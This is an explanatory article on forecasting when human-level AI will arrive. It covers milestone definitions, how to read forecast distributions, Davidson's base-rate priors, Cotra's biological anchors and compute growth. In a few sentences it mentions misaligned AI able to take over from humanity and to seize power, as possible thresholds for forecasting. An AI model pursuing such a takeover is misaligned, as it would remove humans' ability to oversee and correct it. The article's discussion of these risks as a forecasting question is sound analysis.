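# Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive: how the date depends on scientific progress, funding, researchers and precautions

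## What is being dated, and why the date is deeply uncertain

Forecasters of human-level AI try to estimate when machines will be able to do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Many writers call such a machine artificial general intelligence (AGI) and call a forecast of its arrival a "timeline". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec put the date at 2010, and in 1999 he moved it to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a forecasting model built by the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Recent forecasts range from 2027 into the next century.

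Most people who need a date for human-level AI can't wait for a reliable one. A ministry considering whether to fund a research programme that takes ten years to produce results has to decide now whether human-level AI will arrive before then. The answer depends on how long investors keep paying for more computing power, how many capable researchers the companies can find, how fast the science moves, and whether companies or governments hold the work back. Nobody knows any of these things, and before the ministry can ask about them, it has to decide which event it wants to date.

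### The milestones

Forecasters use at least half a dozen milestones. Here are the main ones, roughly from easiest to hardest.

1. Automated coder (AC). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, place this at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. Superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The company would now rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Besides coding, this takes what the field calls research taste: skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
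3. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). It is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project makes this concrete with a test: given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.
4. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every" is a much harsher word than "virtually all", and "more cheaply" adds a condition about cost.
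5. Full automation of labour. Every human occupation has become automatable.

Transformative AI has no fixed place in this order because it is defined by its effects. The analyst Holden Karnofsky originally used the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A narrow system that couldn't do most jobs could still qualify if it sped up science enough. A very capable system kept inside one company might not qualify for years.

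The order of these milestones is less certain than the numbered list suggests. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then surely they can do every occupation, so the fifth milestone should come no later than the fourth. Yet in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the gap to deployment, since it takes full automation to require that businesses actually adopt the machines. Language models largely drafted this RAND review, and its human authors checked it. The AI Futures Project's paraphrase of the same question mentions only occupations becoming automatable, so the 69-year difference depends partly on how people read a few words. The RAND review also uses the label HLMI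 inconsistently, in one place for machines that outperform people at every task and in another for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard.

They also split AI's arrival into three stages, which is the most useful way to sort this out. First a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Then businesses put it to use. Then its effects become visible in productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may agree about all the evidence and both be right. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the early adoption of electricity. The wait may well be shorter for AI, since companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users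 within two months of launch.

Different planners need dates for different stages. Those worried about dangerous capabilities need the first date, because a system can do harm before anyone sells it, but a planner designing a retraining scheme can work from the third.

### Is a vague threshold worth forecasting?

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord rejects the objection that "human-level" is too vague a term to date. He compares it to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't identify the step at which they enter the cloud, but knowing that they would be inside it later helped them plan the route and decide to bring ropes. Ord argues that a vague concept is similarly most useful at a distance and becomes less useful close up. He thinks AI has already reached the stage where it is unclear whether the term applies. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing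 systems count as AGI, a claim he finds premature but debatable.

Ord therefore uses a higher threshold for his own forecast, the point at which AI changes civilisation. He gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress.

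These three can happen at different times, possibly many years apart. An AI able to seize power might exist while employment stays unchanged, and technological progress might double while nearly everyone still has a job. Each example is also vague. It is unclear how anyone could establish that an AI *could* take over, short of watching it happen, or what separates the permanently unemployable from the merely unemployed. Moving the threshold from "human-level" to "transformative" hasn't removed the vagueness, and people could argue for years about whether the world has passed it.

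Ord wants the date in order to know how long people have to prepare, and a crisp milestone answers that only indirectly. For example, several forecasters have used the milestone "AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs". Someone who has dated that milestone still has to work out how it relates to the deadline they care about. They also have to consider the last percent of jobs, which may stay human because the law requires a responsible person or clients want one, and this has little to do with how powerful the AI is. Precise criteria can also distort the answer. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting platforms must choose verifiable criteria, which narrow the target and make it easier to hit, so the platforms' dates are probably too early.

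Both sides have a point, because a vague threshold tied to the planner's purpose is good enough for planning but can't be scored later to find out who forecast well. Ord's three examples are also three different deadlines. Researchers trying to make AI safe face the first and labour ministries face the second, so each would do better to forecast its own deadline than to use one date for all three.

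### How to read a forecast

Once the event is defined, a forecast spreads probability over the years in which it might happen. The table shows the usual ways to describe such a forecast, using Daniel Kokotajlo's as an example. His forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as Forethought reported it in 2026, before he and his co-authors revised it in November 2026.

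| Term | Meaning | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probability | Chance that the event has happened by a given date | 27% by 2028 |
| Most likely year (mode) | The single year with the highest probability | 2028 |
| Median | The year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50% | 2030 |
| 80% interval | From the year it reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90% | 2027 to some year after 2050 |
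| Hazard rate | Chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it hasn't yet | 28%, 49% and 35% for three successive US presidential terms |

Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance that such an AI arrives in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. A term's hazard rate is the chance that the AI arrives during that term if it hasn't arrived earlier. For the second term, this is 35% divided by the 72% chance that the first passes without the event, or 49%. For the third, it is 13% divided by the remaining 37%, or 35%. Because the rate falls, a person with this forecast who saw no such AI by early 2033 should think it less likely to arrive in the next four years than they had thought at the start of the previous four, since its absence would be a sign that some obstacle is delaying it.

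Kokotajlo can consistently name 2028 as the most likely year and still think the event probably won't have happened by then. Suppose there is a steady 10% chance each year that the event happens, if it hasn't happened already. The first year then has a probability of 10%. The second has 9%, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the event has already happened, and the third has 8.1%. The first year is the most likely one, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until the seventh year, or 90% until the twenty-second. The event can't happen before today but can be delayed almost without limit, and the long tail of late years makes the median later than the most likely year.

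Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates for the automated coder. His 10% date is five years before the median, while his 90% date is more than fifty years after it. A headline that gives only "2032" leaves out this range. Ord warns that the public tends to hear a named year as a promise. He expects some of this when 2027 ends, since many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction although it was intended as an illustrative scenario.

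### Risk and deep uncertainty

The date of human-level AI is subject to what Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, who worked on methods for long-term policy, call deep uncertainty. People do not know, or cannot agree on, three things: the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, and how to value the outcomes. Under ordinary risk, the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are not in serious dispute. A life insurer, for example, doesn't know when a given customer will die, but it has mortality tables, and other insurers would accept roughly the same ones.

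Part of the uncertainty comes from the forecasting model. Forecasters often date the automated coder by extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. It is unclear whether that length grows exponentially or faster. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching his model to a plain exponential, with everything else fixed, delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. It is just as unclear at what task length the extrapolation should stop. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that they don't know what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does.

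The probabilities are no more reliable. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this estimate that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive distribution from the authors' model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. A miss this large this soon probably means the distribution was wrong, rather than that the authors were unlucky, and they treat it that way. They looked for the mistake in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

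They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a 2027 arrival below 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). More openness would help, but perhaps less than one would hope, because people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data, as Sarma and colleagues observe.

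A better forecast wouldn't settle disagreements about values. A government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still want opposite responses to it, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

Probabilities are still useful despite this uncertainty, but a published median is one group's judgement under one model, and it is less reliable than a figure from a mortality table.

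### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". An unconditional forecast would also have to allow for the chance that somebody slows development, and for what happens then.

Suppose, for illustration, that the event has a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027 if nobody intervenes and a 10% chance if companies or governments slow the work, and that the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The unconditional chance is then 0.75 × 60% plus 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Accounting for a possible slowdown changes the forecast from likely to slightly less likely than not, even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same.

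A slowdown is also a real possibility. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post as their forecast. If a pause happens, 2027 may pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and their forecast will be neither right nor wrong because its condition won't have been met.

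Forecasts can also depend on conditions that nobody chose. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue, and they acknowledge that a long stagnation would completely change the outlook. Many forecasters leave that assumption unstated, so it helps to ask what must stay true for a predicted date to hold. A conditional forecast is often more useful to someone who can affect the outcome. A minister told that an event has a 20% chance of happening would still know little about whether a particular policy would change that chance to 10% or 30%.

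### What can move the date

- Funding and computing power. Faster growth in spending brings the date forward. Limits on investment, chip production or energy push it back.
- Researchers and ideas. More people, or more productive ones, bring it forward. It moves back if recruitment dries up or if each new improvement takes more effort to find than the last.
- Data. Lifland guesses that a shortage of good training data would delay things a little, mainly if data generated by AI proves a poor substitute.
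- AI doing the research. This brings the date forward, and may already be doing so. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.
- Missing abilities. In December 2025 Kokotajlo named two that seemed plausible to him: learning continually on the job, and learning from as little data as people need. If human-level AI requires them and they prove hard, the date moves back by an unknown amount. A sudden solution could bring it forward just as abruptly.
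- Precautions. Time spent on safety work, a voluntary pause or regulation can all delay the date, by an amount that depends on how many developers take part and for how long.

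## Starting from a base rate counted in years, researchers and compute

The simplest way to forecast human-level AI is to start with a base rate, an estimate drawn from similar cases, which more specific evidence can then raise or lower. This requires almost no knowledge of AI itself. A forecaster can look at how long other ambitious research projects took, account for the seventy years researchers have spent trying and failing to build human-level AI since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, and estimate the probability that they will succeed in the next decade.

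Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked out such a base rate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and is told only, once a year, how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that they haven't succeeded yet. He asks how likely this person should think success is in the coming years. Success means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

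### Deriving the rule

Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for a person who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace put the chance of another sunrise at (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the person had also seen two earlier days, one with a sunrise and one without. By 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing human-level AI, so the same rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036.

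Applied in 1956, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is absurdly high for an ambitious project. The answer also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

Davidson fixes this by keeping the one imaginary success and adding more imaginary failures. Let f be the chance that the first trial succeeds. The forecaster then begins with one success in 1/f imaginary trials. After n real failures, the tally is one success in 1/f + n trials, so the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(1/f + n).

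To find the chance of success within the next k trials, first multiply together the chances that each one fails:

(1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n) × (1/f + n)/(1/f + n + 1) × … × (1/f + n + k − 2)/(1/f + n + k − 1)

Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it. Only the first numerator and the last denominator survive, and subtracting what remains from 1 gives

**chance of success within the next k trials = k / (1/f + n + k − 1)**

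If each year counts as one trial, there have been 70 failures since 1956. If f, the chance of success in the first trial, is 1/300, the chance that human-level AI arrives within the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. If f is 1/100, the chance is 10/179, or 5.6%.

The probability of success in a research field's first year, f, is hard to judge directly, but it can be converted into a duration. With no failures yet, the formula reaches 50% after 1/f − 1 yearly trials. Someone who chooses f = 1/300 in 1956 therefore gives a 50% chance of success by 2255. After seventy years of failure, the same person gives a 50% chance of success within another 369 years, which moves the median date to 2395. Each year without success makes the median date two years later.

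However, seventy failures reduce the near-term chance only slightly, from 1/300 a year to 1/370. Davidson concludes that "they've been failing for ages" is a poor argument for a very low forecast. Anyone with such a low forecast must have believed before the research began that it would take many centuries.

Forecasters must choose how far failures should lower the estimate. Assuming one imaginary success is a middle option. With a tenth of a success, fifty failures would cut an annual chance of 1/100 to 1/600, which looks like an overreaction, while with ten successes they would cut it only to 1/105. Davidson accepts anything from half an imaginary success to one. Across that range, his yearly-trial forecast for 2036, made from 2020 with f at 1/300, varies only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

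### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson estimates f from four reference classes, or groups of comparable cases. He considers the most relevant to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists eleven, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out projects that failed, he discounts it and assumes a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to an f of 1/300. A more optimistic assumption, a 50% chance within 50 years, would make f 1/50.

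Two of the classes set upper limits on f. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, and if history contains two of them, f should be below about 1/130. Scientific fields may also be working on ten transformative technologies at once. Davidson expects fewer than one of these to arrive in twenty years, so he caps f for each at about 1/100.

The best data come from mathematics, where the research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year. Davidson gives this comparison the least weight because proving a conjecture probably isn't much like developing human-level AI.

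He ends up with a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher", and he calls all four arguments fairly weak. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful illustrated guide from a research institute, gives his best guess as 4%. That is a slip: 4% is the chance by 2036 that follows from 1/300.)

### Counting researchers instead of years

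Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, although far more people worked on AI in 2020. Davidson's alternative counts a trial whenever the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI rises by 1%.

The percentage comes from a standard economic model of research. In that model, the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by A^φ, where A is the level of technology and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new work. As long as φ is below 1, A grows as a fixed power of cumulative research, so each 1% increase in cumulative research improves technology by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, that percentage is about 2%. Davidson then assumes that each improvement of a given percentage has the same unknown chance of reaching human-level AI. If he had counted each researcher-year as one trial, the estimated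 chance of success in the next year would be as high as ever, even after a field had grown exponentially for a thousand years without success.

When cumulative research grows by 10% a year, a year contains ln(1.10)/ln(1.01), or about 9.6, trials. At 3% growth, it contains about 3. The first-trial probability, f, also needs converting. Davidson treats 4.3% annual growth as normal, the rate at which the effective number of American researchers grew from 1930 to 2014. That gives 4.2 trials a year, so the 299 years to even odds become about 1,265 trials, and f becomes roughly 1/1,266.

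Suppose cumulative AI research has grown by 10% a year since 1956 and will keep doing so. Then there have been about 671 failed trials, another 96 trials will take place by 2036, and the chance of success by then is 4.7%. If growth were 3% throughout, the chance would be 2.0%. The number of researchers affects the date directly, but with some delay. If the number of researchers in the 10% case stopped growing today, last year's work would be about 9% of the total so far, and ten more such years would add 91%. That would still amount to 65 trials, so the chance of success by 2036 would fall only to 3.2%.

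Data on how fast the AI field is growing are poor. The estimates in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21% a year, and he relies mainly on a count of peer-reviewed papers, which had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. With 11% growth, his 2020 forecast of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced the work, suggested counting the people interested in the question. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling before AI arrives, so a typical member of the group should expect AI soon. That argument only works for forecasters who treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who ever asks the question, an assumption Davidson's method doesn't need.

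### Counting compute

When trials are counted in compute, each trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This requires a conversion between compute and research, which Davidson bases on an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while cumulative research had roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

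The forecast now depends on spending on the largest training run. Davidson assumes that computation becomes a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. The chance of success by 2036 is then 7% if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. For comparison, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million to train.

He also tries comparisons with biology, which he admits are speculative. In one, he assigns even odds of success by the time a training run matches the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years, about 10^24 operations. In another, he assigns even odds by 10^41 operations, his colleague's estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, and counts failures only from 10^21, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks. The evolutionary comparison gives a 17% chance by 2036 and the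 lifetime comparison 12%, even though the evolutionary target is far more distant. This is because GPT-3 had exceeded 10^21 operations by a factor of only about 300, so very few failures counted against the evolutionary forecast.

| Clock | One trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Researchers | A 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
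| Compute | A 1% rise in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The table gives Davidson's chances of success by 2036, as seen from 2020. To combine them, he starts with a weight of 30% on each clock and 10% on the possibility that human-level AI is impossible. He then lowers the weight of any version that made success before 2020 likely. In one test, this cut the weight of an aggressive compute clock from 50% to 23%.

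His central estimates of the probability are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The probability rises more slowly over time because he assumes that growth in the number of researchers drops to about 4% a year after 2036 and that spending on training runs stops rising. His figures for the recent growth of AI research and compute end in 2020.

### How much the inputs matter

The next table applies the formula to yearly trials from 2026 and shows the chance of success within ten years for different start dates. Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. By about 2000, a billion dollars could buy computing power comparable to a human brain's.

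| First-trial probability | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/50 | 2.3% | 7.8% | 11.8% |

With a low f, the start date barely matters, because a person who expected a long wait learns little from failure. Even so, starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, would lower the chance for f = 1/300 to 0.1%. But most of those years saw very little technological progress. When Davidson weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance rises back to almost 2%.

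A constant chance per year is unrealistic, since nobody could have built human-level AI in 1957. Davidson tests whether this matters by supposing that success requires several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success within a century at 25%. His calendar forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because success becomes less likely in the early years and more likely in later ones. So assuming a constant chance changes the forecast little, provided the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements remain.

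The forecast can change a lot if the forecaster knows how many separate problems remain. Even under Laplace's overoptimistic rule, two independent problems that have gone unsolved since 1956 have only a 4% chance of both being solved by 2036, and three have a 0.8% chance. Kokotajlo suggests two abilities that may be missing, continual learning and learning from little data. The 4% figure would apply to them if they were separate problems as old as the field.

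### The reference-class objection

The choice of reference class is harder to defend than the arithmetic. Human-level AI fits with the ambitious technologies that scientists eventually built, but also with immortality and teleportation, two of the "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" that reviewers suggested to Davidson as comparisons. The method doesn't determine which group is the better comparison. Davidson chose his four classes because he could extract a number from them, and he doesn't claim they are the most relevant.

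A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same prior should also work for other technologies in those classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. This is a fair test. Suppose ten such projects have each failed for seventy years and have an f of 1/300. The formula gives each a 2.6% chance of success per decade, so we would expect about one success every forty years, which is believable. With a hundred projects, we would expect 2.6 successes per decade, which is far too many, and nobody knows how to decide which projects to count. Davidson answers that most wild ambitions lack a large, fast-growing research field and so deserve a lower f. That seems right, but it is another judgement that has to be made outside the formula.

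Another critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, rejects the idea of a "first trial" with a sensible probability and calls the method useless. This goes too far, because we can do without the first trial by reading f as a guess about the project's length, though it is still only a guess.

### What the base rate is good for now

The method deliberately ignores how close present systems are to the goal. In 2021 this made its near-term probabilities too high, since the systems of the time obviously fell well short. Davidson suggested that readers who felt sure human-level AI would not arrive by 2025 could count the years until then as failures in advance, which lowers the chance of its arrival by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

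Those years have now passed, and ignoring evidence of progress now skews the formula in the opposite direction. It counts 2025 as one more failure, just like 1975, although METR's estimates suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research. Davidson acknowledges that a prior of this kind loses its value when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters can measure the speed of AI progress fairly well, but they still disagree about how far AI is from human level.

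The base rate is therefore mainly useful for showing how strong the other evidence has to be. A 4.6% chance is odds of about 1 to 21, so to give even odds of human-level AI by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence about 21 times as likely to appear if it arrives by then as if it doesn't. Recent evidence may be that strong, but the forecaster has to avoid counting rapid growth in compute twice, because the 4.6% already partly reflects it.

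The formula also helps forecasters who think current methods are likely enough to stall that the possibility matters. They still have to spread some probability over the decades after a stall, with no trend to extrapolate, and the formula's few percent per decade is a reasonable place to start. Even that may be too high if investors and researchers leave, since research and compute would then grow more slowly.

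## Funding and computing power

Money speeds up AI research mainly by buying computing power. The amount of computation a company can put into training one model is

**training compute = spending on the training run × computation per dollar**

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a $100 million training run uses 10^26.

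In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Together these give 3.75-fold annual growth, close to the fourfold annual growth in compute for the largest training runs. Algorithms have also improved, so each year developers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same performance. Multiplying all three factors gives the growth of effective compute, which the researchers conservatively round down to tenfold a year.

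The final training run is a small part of an AI company's spending on compute. A comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 rerun of a forecasting model by Davidson, cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. OpenAI's total compute bill for 2024 was $7 billion, and most of that compute went to experiments, which researchers use to test ideas before a big run. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in one calculation that final training takes a tenth of a company's research compute. Such a company could make its next run ten times larger by cancelling every experiment. That increase would equal about twenty months of normal growth, but it would work only once and leave no compute for finding better algorithms.

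### The compute-threshold method

If compute is the main constraint, a forecaster can estimate how much compute human-level AI requires and then work out when somebody will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra did this for Open Philanthropy in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, in the form of a single model run in many copies.

Nobody knew how much computation such a model would need, so Cotra turned to the one working example of general intelligence, the human brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, an illustrated summary, describes her six estimates of how much computation "trained" it. Two are totals over a lifetime and over evolution, like those Davidson used. Her lifetime figure is well above his 10^24 operations, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural equivalents.

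Three others start from the brain's speed. They assume that the AI performs about as many operations as a brain does while processing one second's worth of human experience, and that it has as many adjustable parameters as is typical for a neural network of that size. Scaling laws, which relate a network's size to the data it needs, then give the number of training examples. The requirement is

**operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples**

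The middle term, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for running a long project. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years, and named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor is similar, but bases the number of parameters on the number of bytes in human DNA.

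| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight | Affordable at Cotra's growth rate | Affordable at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 2027 | 2026 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 2037 | 2030 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2040 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2044 | 2032 |
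| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 2050 | 2035 |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2060 | 2038 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The dates in the table come from a simplified version of Cotra's projection. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, when a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations. If algorithms were by then four times as efficient as in 2020, that run would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 operations using 2020 algorithms. She projected that from 2025 spending would double every two years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Together, these trends make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. The simplified version leaves out her ceilings, such as a spending limit of 1% of the largest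 country's GDP, which would make the latest dates later still.

Ajeya Cotra's full model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she chose 2050 as her median. Her conservative inputs moved the median to 2090, and her aggressive ones moved it to 2040 (*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*).

### What the reviews found wrong

The last column of the table uses the growth rate that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reported in February 2026. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Davidson's successor to Cotra's model with Epoch's data. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold. (*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives about 12-fold against 2.5-fold. Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to the lower of the two expected rates.)

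Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed efficiency gains of around 30% a year, based mainly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, but the actual figure was closer to 200%. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Astral Codex Ten says the older forecasts got spending and hardware prices nearly right. For spending, this is fair up to 2025. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion in 2025 required spending to nearly triple every year from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4.5's $400 million was within a factor of three of that forecast. But Cotra expected spending to grow only 1.4-fold a year after 2025. If the trend of 2.5-fold growth a year continues, her spending forecast will soon be far too low.

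In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), Cotra corrected another mistake, writing that her 2020 figure for computation per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and training runs used more of each chip's capacity. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold error moves the date by only two and a half years. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year.

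Cotra's median moved to 2040 in the same update, mostly for other reasons. She had decided that AI that could automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world, even if it couldn't yet do other sciences. She also thought spending should respond to progress, since profitable AI products would attract more investment than a fixed trend allows for.

Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, did worse than Cotra at predicting spending. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar ran Cotra's model with superforecasters' predictions from a 2022 tournament. They expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but a run had already cost more than that by 2023. They also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after 2024. Their predictions moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090, and the spending forecasts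 were the largest reason for the change.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have settled Cotra's late date in advance, and that if she had estimated faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, replies that she had little room to adjust, because the image-recognition study was the only one of its kind she had. The commenter points out that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her timeline in several other ways, so she evidently could have adjusted the model. Neither can prove their case, but the disagreement is a good reason to check whether a forecaster's inputs all shift the forecast toward the fashionable answer.

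When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the date of human-level AI moved to 2030. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives late 2034 after updating only the inputs, and late 2028 after also assuming that AI could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. These dates depend on a compute requirement that nobody has tested. AI Futures Project notes that Davidson's model took its method for setting the requirement from Cotra, so better data on growth can't show whether the requirement is right. Epoch's Direct Approach estimates the requirement from scaling laws instead of the brain and gives a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

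Fast growth makes the threshold matter less. The dates for the six anchors span 33 years at Cotra's rate but 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, which may not last that long.

### What growth would require

The next table projects the costs of GPT-4.5 and of OpenAI's 2024 compute forward, assuming they grow 2.5-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* forecasts that the leading training runs of 2027 will draw between hundreds of megawatts and a few gigawatts. For illustration, the last column starts from one gigawatt in 2027 and assumes that each year compute grows fourfold and chips become 1.5 times as energy-efficient.

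| Year | Final training run | One company's compute bill | Power for the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $6 billion | $270 billion | 2.7 gigawatts |
| 2030 | $39 billion | $1.7 trillion | 19 gigawatts |
| 2035 | $3.8 trillion | $167 trillion | 2,600 gigawatts |

By 2028, one company would have to get close to 1% of American GDP from customers or investors to pay for a single year's compute. Revenue has so far grown fast enough to make this conceivable. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. The same report says that forecasters in a survey had underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts revenue growth in 2025 at 200–300% for OpenAI and about 800% for Anthropic.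 All of these figures are unaudited, and an annualised figure scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year.

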